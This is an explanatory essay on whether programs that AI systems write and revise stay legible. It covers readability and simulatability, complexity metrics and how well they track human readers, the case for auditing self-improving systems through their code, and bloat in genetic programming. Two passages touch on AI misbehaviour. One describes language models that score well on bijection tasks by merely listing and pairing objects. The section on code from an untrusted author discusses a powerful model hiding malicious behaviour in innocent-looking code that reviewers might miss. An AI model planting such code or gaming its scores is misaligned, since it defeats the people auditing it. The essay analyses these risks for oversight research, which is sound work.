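# Do programs that AI systems write and revise for themselves stay readable?

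## What it means for a program to be legible

Some AI systems improve by writing programs and then revising them. The program may be a formula, a list of if-then rules, a library of functions, or the system's own source code. Each of these is a symbolic artifact, a text in a language whose symbols have fixed meanings. A neural network instead stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. There are often billions of them, and hardly any has a meaning on its own that a person could put into words. In a program, `y % 4` is the remainder after dividing y by 4, and anyone can look that up. Many people therefore hope that humans can read and audit a system that learns by writing code, even after many revisions.

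Several lines of research produce such systems. In genetic programming, a computer keeps a population of programs, scores each one on a task, and breeds the next generation by recombining and mutating the best. In some recent systems, a language model does the recombining and mutating. Program synthesis is the search for a program that fits a specification or a set of examples, and some synthesis systems turn recurring code fragments into reusable functions. Rule learners build lists of if-then statements and revise them as new data arrive. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, write and run code in a loop. The ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Some agents edit their scaffold, thereby rewriting part of the program they run in.

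Whether programs that AI systems write and revise for themselves stay readable depends partly on how repeated revision changes them and partly on why someone is reading them. A program is legible to the extent that a person can, with reasonable effort, understand what it does and why. Legibility covers several abilities, and a reader can have one without another even when a function is only a few lines long.

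### One function written three ways

A year in the Gregorian calendar is a leap year if 4 divides it, except that a century year also has to be divisible by 400. A plain version in the programming language Python follows the rule closely:

```python
def leap_plain(y):
    if y % 4 != 0:
        return False
    if y % 100 != 0:
        return True
    return y % 400 == 0
```

An automated search that scores programs only on their answers could just as well end up with this:

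```python
def leap_padded(y):
    century = y // 100
    drift = (3 * century + y) % 4
    if y % 4 != 0:
        return False
    if drift > 3:
        return century % 2 == 0
    if y % 100 != 0:
        return True
    return y % 400 == 0
```

Both versions give the same answers. A remainder after division by 4 is never greater than 3, so the line under `if drift > 3` never runs. Deleting four lines of what programmers call dead code restores the plain version.

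Hüffner (2025), in *A leap year check in three instructions*, found a version with no branches at all:

```python
def leap_formula(y):
    return ((y * 1073750999) & 3221352463) <= 126976
```

The `&` sign compares two numbers in binary and keeps only the digits that are 1 in both. Hüffner fixed the shape of the formula and used z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, to find the constants. After about half an hour, it found constants that give the right answer for every year from 0 to 102,499. He spends much of the article explaining why they work. Roughly, three groups of binary digits in the product replace the three divisibility tests, and a single comparison checks all three groups at once.

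Readability is how easily a reader can follow the text of a program line by line. By this measure, the plain version and the padded version are both very readable. But a reader of the padded version also has to work out that `drift` never matters, and the variable names make this harder because they seem related to the calendar. Every operation in the formula is elementary, yet a reader who follows all of them learns nothing about leap years.

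A program is simulatable if a person can correctly predict its output from its text in reasonable time. The idea comes from research on interpretable machine learning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. He adds that simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. These can differ a lot. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes while any single input passes through ten of them. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can test it by counting users' correct predictions and timing them.

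The plain version easily passes by either standard. The formula passes only if "reasonable time" allows for a calculator. For the year 1900, the product is 2,040,126,898,100 and the `&` operation leaves 126,980, which is four above the threshold, so 1900 was not a leap year. For 2000, the result is 126,976, which equals the threshold, so 2000 was a leap year. Somebody could get every year right this way without knowing why the formula works.

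Auditability is whether an inspector can find out if a program has a property that matters, such as a fault or a hidden shortcut. The formula is surprisingly easy to audit. A loop of a few lines can compare it with the plain version for all 102,500 years in its range, and a computer takes only a moment to establish whether the two always agree. Running the loop one year beyond that range shows that the formula wrongly makes 102,500 a leap year. So an inspector can audit a program that nobody can comfortably read. But this audit needed a short list of possible inputs and a trusted version to compare against, and people mostly ask for legible programs when they have neither. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes interpretability as a fallback for such cases, because if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check that reasoning against requirements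 that the usual scores leave out.

### Readable but hard to predict, predictable but hard to check

Code can be easy to read and still hard to predict. For example, a short program can repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and count the steps until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps, but no one can see that by looking at the code. Similarly, Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, judged several programs evolved by language models to be human-readable but largely opaque even to specialists.

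People can also mispredict what much smaller pieces of code will do. In the programming language C, 013 means eleven, because a leading zero marks a number as base eight. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, collected 19 patterns that might mislead readers in this way. They wrote 63 pairs of programs, each about four lines long. Both programs in a pair did the same thing, but only one contained the pattern. They asked 73 people what the programs would print. For 15 of the 19 patterns, people made significantly more mistakes on the version that contained the pattern.

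Correctly predicting a program's output does not prove much about understanding either. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, had 14 programmers, nine of them professionals, talk through programs from the same collection while working out the output. Some gave the correct answer without understanding the code, and others understood the code but made a mistake elsewhere. The study is small, but even a few such cases are a problem for a field that often tests comprehension by asking people to evaluate code by hand.

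A much larger study tested the gap between predicting what a model will do and catching its faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a simple linear formula. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, and some people saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were identical in every condition.

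People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients of an eight-feature formula guessed worse than people who saw none. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula predicted a price that was much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the coefficients had the cause of this error on the screen, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

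The likely cause is attention. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and a trained engineer looking for a fault is in a different position, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size in code review. Still, if people miss a fault in a formula with two coefficients because nothing points them to it, it seems optimistic to assume that they will find a fault in ten thousand lines of code merely because they can read the code.

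### Measuring legibility by counting

Testing how easily people can read a program is slow and expensive, so researchers and toolmakers mostly use substitute measures that a computer can calculate from the program's text. The crudest measure is the number of lines of code.

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. It is calculated from a graph of the function, with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move from one step to the next. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of nodes, plus 2. The plain leap-year function has two tests, three return statements and a common exit, which makes 6 nodes. Two arrows leave each test and one leaves each return statement, which makes 7 arrows. Its complexity is therefore 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. For simple functions, a shortcut is to count the decisions and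 add 1.

Maurice Halstead's measures, from 1977, count symbols rather than paths. Halstead volume is N × log₂ n, where N is the total number of operators and operands and n is the number of different ones. Tools differ in what they count. If we count only the arithmetic, bitwise and comparison signs and the names and numbers they connect, the plain version has 15 symbols of 8 kinds, so its volume is 15 × log₂ 8 = 15 × 3 = 45.

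The newest of these measures is cognitive complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017 specifically to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds 1 for each break in straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and more when one such structure sits inside another, so a loop inside a loop adds 2 and a condition inside that adds 3.

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | Halstead volume |
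|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Padded | 10 | 4 | 3 | 132 |
| Formula | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

All four measures detect the padding, and they also rate the formula as by far the simplest. Rewarding a system for low scores would therefore encourage it to choose the formula.

### How well the counts track human readers

Ordinary code may not look like that formula. The best evidence on ordinary code is a meta-analysis, *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020). It collected data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 code snippets and about 24,000 individual human evaluations, and correlated cognitive complexity with what each experiment had measured.

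Complexity correlated reasonably well with the time people needed (0.54), although single studies ranged from −0.03 to 0.94. Its correlation with people's own ratings of how understandable a snippet was came to −0.29, meaning that more complex code was rated lower. The correlation with the share of correct answers was only −0.13, and single studies ranged from −0.52 to 0.57, so even the direction varied. One study of 12 snippets used a brain scanner and found a correlation of 0.00. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers make up for difficult code by spending longer on it, which would explain why complexity is more strongly related to time than to correctness. That may work for a volunteer with a short snippet, but it is less likely to work when the amount of code grows and the reader's time does not.

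Most of the older measures do worse. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, Scalabrino and colleagues checked 121 measures, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, against the performance of professional developers and found none that captured understandability. Combining several measures helped somewhat. Lavazza and colleagues' predictions of comprehension time from such measures were off by about 30% on average, according to *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025).

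In an older experiment from the same review, Kasto and colleagues analysed a first-year Java exam that asked students to give the output of some pieces of code and to explain in plain English what others did. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated with performance on the output questions, but no measure correlated significantly with performance on the explanations. The programs were very short, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that counting branches helps measure simulatability and is of little use for measuring whether a reader grasps the code's purpose.

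Brain and eye measurements give some idea of what the counts leave out. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Peitek and colleagues in which cyclomatic complexity had no correlation with the demand on any brain area, while lines of code and Halstead's measures had a medium correlation with mental load. Difficult algorithms made of simple constructs took a lot of effort but scored low on the classical measures, a milder case of the problem with the leap-year formula. *NRevisit* (2025) reports a measure that still requires a reader, the number of times the reader's eyes return to the same piece of code. It follows mental load far more closely, with correlations above 0.9 against brain-wave recordings, though the whole-program comparison covers only four programs.

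Even a better formula would not capture how legibility varies between readers and over time. As *GazePrinter* (2026) points out, cyclomatic and cognitive complexity give a program the same value for every programmer and at every time, whereas the same file can be obvious to the person who wrote it last week and baffling to a newcomer. Research on interpretable machine learning ran into a related difficulty with its proxies for interpretability, such as the number of operations in a model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) included people in the process of choosing models, and their results suggest that the proxy that best matches human preference varies by dataset.

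These counts are still useful. They are easy to compute, they catch padding, and a function with a cyclomatic complexity of 80 is almost certainly unpleasant to read. Studies of coding agents use them too, sometimes in derived forms such as structural erosion (the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex) or alongside verbosity (the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated). But a low score is poor evidence that a program is legible, and it may not even show that the code is easy for machines to work with. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had coding agents extend code that either a human or an agent had written, and analysed 405 cases in which the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Differences between the two versions in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead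 volume and number of lines did not explain which one the agent failed on. A better predictor was whether the agent-written version had changed how the program checks its inputs or handles errors, which multiplied the odds that only the human-written version led to success by 1.83. Such a change can be as small as replacing an error message with a default value, and it barely affects the counts.

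## The argument that readable programs make self-improvement auditable

People who hope to audit self-improving systems by reading them usually start from the fact that a program's source code is what runs. The code can be hard to follow, but it can't be wrong about the program in the way that a description of a neural network can be wrong about the network.

### Where the hope comes from

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, builds on this fact to criticize the common practice of training a model that nobody can understand, then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model agrees with the first in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, so nobody can be sure which explanations to believe. If it agreed every time, there would be no reason to keep the original. Rudin would rather restrict the model's form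 from the start so people can read the model itself.

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that the learning algorithm CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that needs more than 130 factors. She also argues that readable models are easier to improve. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, finding false assumptions and correcting the data.

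In Rudin's examples, people decide what to revise. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, make a more modest claim about programs that a machine revises. Their system, FunSearch, prompts a language model for new versions of a function and builds on those that score well. They write that the resulting programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". A raw solution might be a list of more than 200,000 vectors, while the program that generates it is a few lines long. They say this is because FunSearch is more likely to build on shorter programs and because a language model trained on human code tends to write similar code. By reading one function that FunSearch produced, they noticed a symmetry and used it to find better solutions. But almost anything is easier to read than a list that long,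 so we can't tell from this comparison how readable the programs are next to code that a person wrote.

Later statements of the hope often drop the comparison. Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, write that making AI systems answer in code leads to "intrinsic interpretability", because an expert can examine the code directly. This mattered in their work because they wanted programs that match two families of mathematical objects one to one in an illuminating way, and the language models sometimes just listed both families and paired them off in order. Such a program scores well but teaches a mathematician nothing, and a reader can spot the trick in the code. *ResearchEVO* (2026) extends the argument to the code's history, describing a system that tracks changes to a program's logic separately from changes to its structure, so that people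 can trace each improvement to one or the other.

The most ambitious version of the argument is *Constructability*, a 2024 LessWrong post by Segerie and Gédéon. They propose building AI systems out of ordinary code instead of training large networks. Language models would write the code and submit each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that others review before it takes effect. Reviewers could look for backdoors or power-seeking in the code, test each module on its own, and trace when and why any change was made. Segerie and Gédéon describe their post as armchair reasoning and consider their case for feasibility stronger than their case for safety.

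By 2026, researchers had applied similar ideas to the software around language models and to network weights. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) have a coding agent rewrite a language model's scaffold, and they argue that coding models tend to propose coherent algorithms rather than brittle, hard-coded solutions. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) have an agent set a network's weights directly in code, without training. On 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, the agent's networks made no mistakes on 2,000 new examples per task, often by implementing a known algorithm.

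To test whether the networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had a language model describe each one in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt networks for these 13 tasks made no mistakes either. They had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, compared with 2,043 times for networks that the model built without a description. The descriptions clearly captured something about how the networks work, but the reader was a language model, so this is only indirect evidence that people could understand them.

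### Five premises

These authors want different things, and none of them needs every step of the argument that follows. But to get from readable code to auditable self-improvement, we need five premises:

1. What changes when the system improves is program text, not something hidden.
2. The text stays small and structured enough to read as the system revises it.
3. Whoever can read the text can predict what the program will do.
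4. Someone has the time to read it, and does.
5. Such reading catches what matters.

If all five hold, people can find out whether a system that rewrites itself has picked up a fault or a hidden shortcut. To see why the argument needs each of them, imagine a shop where an AI system decides on refunds and revises its own rules every night, and a manager must audit those rules.

Suppose one rule is to pay the refund if a language model judges the complaint to be honest, and the system improves by retraining that model. The shop's decisions change, but the rules stay the same and are just as readable. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing the language model, so every improvement is in a single Python file. Even then, the file mostly determines what input the model receives, and the decisions still depend heavily on the model's weights.

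Now suppose that only the text changes, but it grows from ten rules to forty thousand. The manager can still read any one of the rules, but not all of them. Even a list of a few lines can be hard to predict if one rule changes the conditions that another depends on, as in the program that halves or triples a number and in some of the evolved programs that Herrmann and Pallez studied. An auditor can see some faults without predicting anything, such as a password left in the file, but most of what an auditor wants to know is what the program will do.

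The manager also has to read the rules. Their legibility makes no difference if the system revises them every minute or the manager approves each change unread. Segerie and Gédéon accept that the code "might be huge" and want language models to do much of the reviewing. In Lee and colleagues' most demanding setting, the coding agent reads a median of 82 files per round of revision, which few people would do. But if an AI system does the reading, the auditor has to trust that system too. A computer could instead check a proof about every change, as in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change helps. The proof would then make the system auditable, and the code wouldn't need to be readable.

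A manager could read every rule, predict every decision and still miss the problem. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a formula's coefficients corrected its worst error less than people who couldn't. Sometimes the problem isn't in the text. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less aggressive treatment. Such a rule is quick to read, but a reader has to know how hospitals treat people with asthma to see what is wrong with it.

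An exhaustive test, like the one for the leap-year formula, can succeed even when several of these premises are false. But it works equally well on unreadable code, so it doesn't support the idea that readability is what makes a system auditable.

### Long rule lists and compact networks

Lipton argues that symbolic form alone does not make a model interpretable. In his view, linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. People can disagree about how large a model can get before they stop understanding it, but because human cognition is limited, he expects their answers to differ by no more than several orders of magnitude. A system that keeps adding rules will therefore eventually become too large for anyone to understand.

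Each part of a long list can still have an intuitive meaning even when nobody can take in the whole, a property Lipton calls decomposability. That helps an auditor who is looking for a single bad rule. But Lipton warns that the meaning of a part can be fragile. In a linear model, for example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

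One reply to the problem of size is to make size expensive. Rudin would have the learning algorithm minimise

error + λ × size

where error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, size is the number of rules, and λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Without a price, she notes, a method might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a blunter approach, which is to cap the depth of decision trees.

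Rudin also gives a reason to expect that simple models will often lose little accuracy. When data is limited, many models are usually about equally accurate, and the larger that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Her evidence comes mostly from data whose features already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, so it may not apply to whole programs.

She also replies that even when a model has to be large, its individual decisions can have short explanations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, for instance if the applicant has at least four bad past trades. The full model takes pages, yet a single true condition fully explains a refusal. This works well for the applicant but is less useful to an auditor, who has to read every condition to find out whether any of them is bad.

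Segerie and Gédéon cite the chess program Stockfish, which improved without getting longer. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its code stayed at about 14,000 lines while its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose from 2748 to 3528. With a gap that large, the stronger player should score about 99% of the points. It's a good example, but human programmers reviewed and tested the changes, the rules of chess stayed fixed, and Stockfish began using a neural network in 2020.

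An auditor who can't read the whole program might still be able to read each change. *AIChilles* (2026) reports that AI evolution can replace simple heuristics with code that is sometimes ten times as long. It suggests limiting each revision to a small change, such as one condition or one helper function, and testing it before accepting it, though this slows progress. But even a small edit can have a large effect. A new rule at the top of an if-else list takes cases away from the rules below it, and Lee and colleagues point out that a small change to a scaffold can affect behaviour many steps later.

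### Whether anything is easier to study than weights

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, questions whether readable alternatives to large networks exist. It argues that general intelligence is probably connectionist, meaning that it needs a massive number of simple, uniform, connected units. Evolution made animals smarter by scaling up their brains, and trained networks took only a few years to beat vision and translation programs that engineers had spent years building. The essay also argues that systems based on matrix multiplication are by far the easiest to understand of the connectionist systems we know to be possible. Researchers can copy their weights and read every value, whereas just measuring the connection strengths in a more brain-like device could be very difficult.

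According to the essay, most of the difficulty of interpreting a model comes from its domain. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent much about the world, so it would be hard to interpret in any form. Mehta and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their agent used the same method for language tasks as for arithmetic and sorting. Its networks for the algorithmic tasks shrank to about 200 parameters on average, while those for language stayed near 190,000 and were less accurate. The best network for judging whether a text is positive or negative relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns.

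In the comments on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, one reader said the argument largely contradicts itself. If researchers can translate a network into a high-level design, then such a design exists, and people could try to write it directly. The author answered that a design can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, networks of a common type seem to have exactly equivalent decision trees, but the trees may be enormous, and a search over decision trees might never reach them. Another commenter suggested that writing the design directly would be slower but not hopeless, since people had hand-coded reasonably successful ways of evaluating chess positions before networks replaced them.

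Segerie and Gédéon think their own plan depends heavily on the answer to this question, and their prototype doesn't settle it. The prototype recognises one class of flower with 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network, and its parts are themselves small trained networks.

If the essay is right, the first premise fails for general-purpose AI, because the part that improves would be the weights. The premise could still hold for narrower things, such as rule lists, evolved functions and the scaffold around a frozen model. The essay compares whole approaches to building intelligence and gives no reason to think weights are easier to read than a short program that does the same job.

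### Code from an author nobody trusts

Short, plain code can still mislead if its author wants it to. This matters for Segerie and Gédéon's plan because the programmer is a powerful neural network, which they would confine to a lab because they can't guarantee it is safe. A commenter on *Constructability* mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which people hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. A planted fault can look just like an honest mistake, so the commenter concluded that fully guarding against malicious code means guarding against all bugs. Code reviewers can rarely promise anything close to that. Segerie and Gédéon set aside the deepest kind of deception as a working hypothesis, because they think people probably overestimate the risk.

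The commenter's suggested remedy was to forbid code that is hard to check. For example, the coding standard of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires nearly every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a checking tool can confirm, and it bans functions that call themselves. Rules like these make some kinds of bug much easier to rule out, even for a reader who doesn't understand what the program is for. They don't prevent code from following the rules but making the wrong decision, such as refusing a refund to a customer who is owed one.

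## Bloat in evolved programs

Genetic programming offers the longest record of whether a system's programs stay small enough for people to read. Since the early 1990s, researchers have seen evolved programs keep growing long after they stopped getting better. They call this bloat, meaning growth in program size without a matching gain in performance.

### One generation

In the standard form of genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, every program is a tree. The expression (x × y) − (x + 2), for example, is a tree of seven nodes, with the minus sign at the root, the multiplication and the addition below it, and the variables and the 2 as leaves.

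A run starts with a population of random trees, often a few hundred. The computer tests each one on a set of cases and gives it a score, called its fitness. Then it picks parents, with better odds for fitter programs. One common method is the tournament, in which the computer draws perhaps seven programs at random and picks the best.

Most children come from crossover, which cuts a random subtree out of each parent and swaps the two. In *Genetic Programming*, McDermott and O'Reilly (2012) cross the tree above with 3 × y. Swapping x × y for y produces y − (x + 2) and 3 × (x × y). The parents had seven and three nodes and the children have five each, so crossover moved nodes without adding any. Mutation replaces a random subtree with a newly generated one, for instance turning y − (x + 2) into y − sin x. The children then replace the old population and the cycle repeats, with no step that rewards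 short code.

Suppose that after some generations the population contains this tree:

```
      +
     / \
    y   ×
       / \
      −   +
     / \ / \
    x  x ×  2
        / \
       3   y
```

It stands for y + (x − x) × (3 × y + 2). Because x − x is always 0, these eleven nodes compute y. The rest is an intron, code that has no effect on the program's output. *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of intron. The five nodes of 3 × y + 2 are inviable, because evolution can replace them with anything and the program will still return y. The x − x is unoptimised. A single 0 would do the same job, but if a mutation turns x − x into x − 3, the 3 × y + 2 starts to affect the output.

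According to Silva, most of the evolved programs in Koza's book contained code that could be deleted without changing the results, and Koza routinely tidied the final programs by hand.

### Trees with a million nodes

In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000), Langdon let programs grow almost without limit on two small problems. One was to find a formula that matches x⁴ − x² at ten points, which a person can write with eleven nodes. In nine of ten runs the population bloated, and in three of them it hit the limit of a million nodes before generation 600. Langdon fitted a power law to the growth in average size over the generations. Up to generation 50 the exponent was about 1, so size grew in proportion to the number of generations. By generation 400 it was 1.9, so doubling the number of generations nearly quadrupled the size.

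The shape of random trees explains the exponent. A random binary tree with n internal nodes is about 2√(πn) levels deep, so n is about depth² / 4π. On average, the trees got deeper at a roughly steady rate of 2.4 levels per generation, so their size should grow roughly with the square of the number of generations.

The other problem was the 6-multiplexer, in which two binary inputs form an address that selects one of four other inputs as the output. The exponent reached only 1.5 on this problem. In some generations all 500 programs had the same fitness, so selection could not favor any of them, and Langdon thinks this slowed the growth.

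Langdon (2017) returned to the multiplexer in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* and ran it for much longer. In a typical run, all 500 trees gave the right answer for all 64 possible inputs by generation 312, but they kept growing, and one reached a million nodes in generation 5,355. A tree from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected its output. By generation 4,000 the trees had between 843 and 328,723 nodes, but the code that affected their output occupied the same 721 positions near the root across all the trees.

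Langdon also found signs of a limit. In ten runs with only 50 trees and no cap on size, the largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end the average size had fallen to 6% of the maximum or less. Langdon suggests that once trees are big enough, crossover almost never changes the working core, so no child is worse than its parents. Selection then stops favouring larger trees, and size drifts up and down at random. The balance should lie near the population size times the size of the working core. For the 500-tree runs that is 500 × 497, or about 250,000 nodes, which would limit memory use but do little for readability.

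### Why programs grow

In the 1990s Walter Tackett suggested that introns spread by hitchhiking. If a useless subtree is next to a useful one, crossover copies both, and selection doesn't remove the useless part because it does no harm. This plausibly explains how introns spread, but less clearly why they keep getting bigger.

A second idea, which Tackett credited to Andrew Singleton, is that introns protect a program from crossover. If crossover picks a random node in the eleven-node tree above, it lands in the inviable part 5 times out of 11, and the child then computes the same thing as its parent. If the inviable part had 500 nodes, this would happen 99% of the time. Late in a run, nearly every crossover that changes a program's behaviour makes it worse. Programs padded with introns therefore have more children that are as good as they are, and those children become parents in turn.

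Soule and Foster tested the protective explanation by keeping a child only if it was strictly better than its parents and otherwise keeping a parent, and growth almost stopped. But Silva reports that Sean Luke objected that filling the population with copies of parents might only delay growth. Luke then barred crossover from inviable code, so the code could no longer protect anything. This greatly reduced the amount of inviable code, but the trees kept growing because unoptimised code replaced it. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (1999) also tests the protective explanation and finds it incomplete.

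The explanation that bloat protects programs from crossover damage may still be right in a broader form. In Langdon's long multiplexer runs, crossover rarely did damage, and much of the protection came from large subtrees that happened to give the same output for every input. Introns in the narrow sense did not account for it. In one typical run, once the whole population had reached top fitness, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in code inside such subtrees. Small trees were less protected, and 90% of the children that were less fit than their parents had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size.

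Soule thought there had to be another cause, because some growth remained when he also kept children that were only as good as their parents. He proposed removal bias, which arises because crossover removes one branch and inserts another. In the eleven-node tree, a removal is sure to be harmless only if it falls within the five inviable nodes, but the inserted branch can be any size. Harmless changes therefore tend to add more nodes than they remove. In a later experiment, Soule and Heckendorn found that the damage from crossover rose with the size of the branch removed and hardly depended on the size of the branch inserted.

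Langdon and Poli, in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), argue that bloat can occur without introns because there are more long programs than short ones. With four functions of two arguments each and six input variables, there are 144 possible trees of three nodes, 6,912 of five nodes and 414,720 of seven. Langdon found that, above a certain size, the share of trees with a given fitness barely changes with length. Nearly all the programs that do a job equally well are therefore long. Once improvements become rare, the search drifts among these equally good programs and ends up at long ones.

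This explanation applies to any search that can change a program's length and scores only its behaviour, including one in which a language model writes the variants, unless something in the process favours short programs. It also predicted the near-quadratic growth of the trees for x⁴ − x², whereas Langdon points out that the intron explanations don't predict a growth rate. But in the longer runs of 2017, tree sizes didn't follow the predicted distribution, and they sometimes fell for many generations for reasons Langdon couldn't establish.

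*Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) makes a related argument about linear genetic programming, where a program is a list of instructions instead of a tree. It argues that when a search is a given number of edits from its target, a randomly sampled program with one extra instruction is expected to bring the search closer than a program without the extra instruction. In the paper's experiments, programs grew consistently even though each change was as likely to remove instructions as to add them.

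The most recent theory that Silva covers, Poli and colleagues' crossover bias theory, also attributes bloat to crossover, but for a different reason. Crossover doesn't change the average program size, but it does change the spread of sizes. If it swaps the whole of one seven-node tree for a single leaf of another, the children have one node and thirteen. Repeated many times, this fills the population with tiny programs, balanced by a few huge ones. Tiny programs are usually bad at the task, so selection removes them and the average size rises. The theory predicts that a cap on program size, which would normally be expected to slow growth, will speed it up early in a run by producing more small programs, and a test found this effect.

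Still, crossover can't be the only cause. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) evolved formulas for five real datasets, and the trees grew larger with 80% mutation and 20% crossover than with 20% mutation and 80% crossover. They had expected more crossover to cause more bloat.

These theories are mostly compatible, and Silva points out that all of them depend on selection. In experiments where the computer picked parents at random, programs did not bloat. Removing selection is not a practical way to prevent bloat, however, because the search would then find nothing useful.

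### Calculating growth, and cancelling it

According to Kubalík's *Genetic Programming & Bloat*, the theories of bloat share the idea that adding material to a tree is more strongly correlated with better fitness than removing material is. They disagree about what causes this correlation. Its effect on tree size is easy to calculate.

Take N programs with lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, and fitnesses f₁, f₂ and so on. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program with twice the fitness has twice the chance of becoming a parent, so the chance of picking program i is fᵢ divided by the total fitness, which is N times the mean fitness. Assume also that variation leaves the average length unchanged, as subtree crossover does. The expected mean length in the next generation is then the sum of each length times its chance:

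expected new mean length = mean(ℓ × f) / mean(f)

The covariance of length and fitness is mean(ℓ × f) − mean(ℓ) × mean(f). Subtracting the old mean length from both sides of the equation therefore gives

expected change in mean length = Cov(ℓ, f) / mean(f)

*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) connects this kind of equation to Price's theorem, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of an inherited trait. Here the trait is program length. If longer programs are even slightly fitter on average, the average length in the population grows.

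Suppose three programs have lengths 10, 20 and 30 and fitnesses 1, 2 and 2. The mean length is 20 and the mean fitness is 5/3. The mean of length times fitness is (10 + 40 + 60) / 3 = 110/3, so the covariance is 110/3 − 100/3 = 10/3. Dividing this by the mean fitness gives 2, so the expected mean length rises from 20 to 22. It rises even though the longest program is no fitter than the middle one, because the shortest program is less fit than both.

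Parsimony pressure is a penalty on size during the search. It replaces the fitness f with f − cℓ, where c is the price of one node. The covariance of length with this adjusted fitness is Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ), and the expected growth is zero when that is zero:

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

In the example, the variance of the lengths is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 200/3, so c is (10/3) / (200/3) = 0.05.

| Length | Fitness | Chance of selection | Adjusted fitness | New chance |
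|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 20 | 2 | 40% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 30 | 2 | 40% | 0.5 | 25% |

With the new chances, the expected mean length is 2.5 + 10 + 7.5 = 20 nodes. However, the penalty also gives the ten-node program the same chance as the thirty-node program, even though the shorter program is only half as good at the task.

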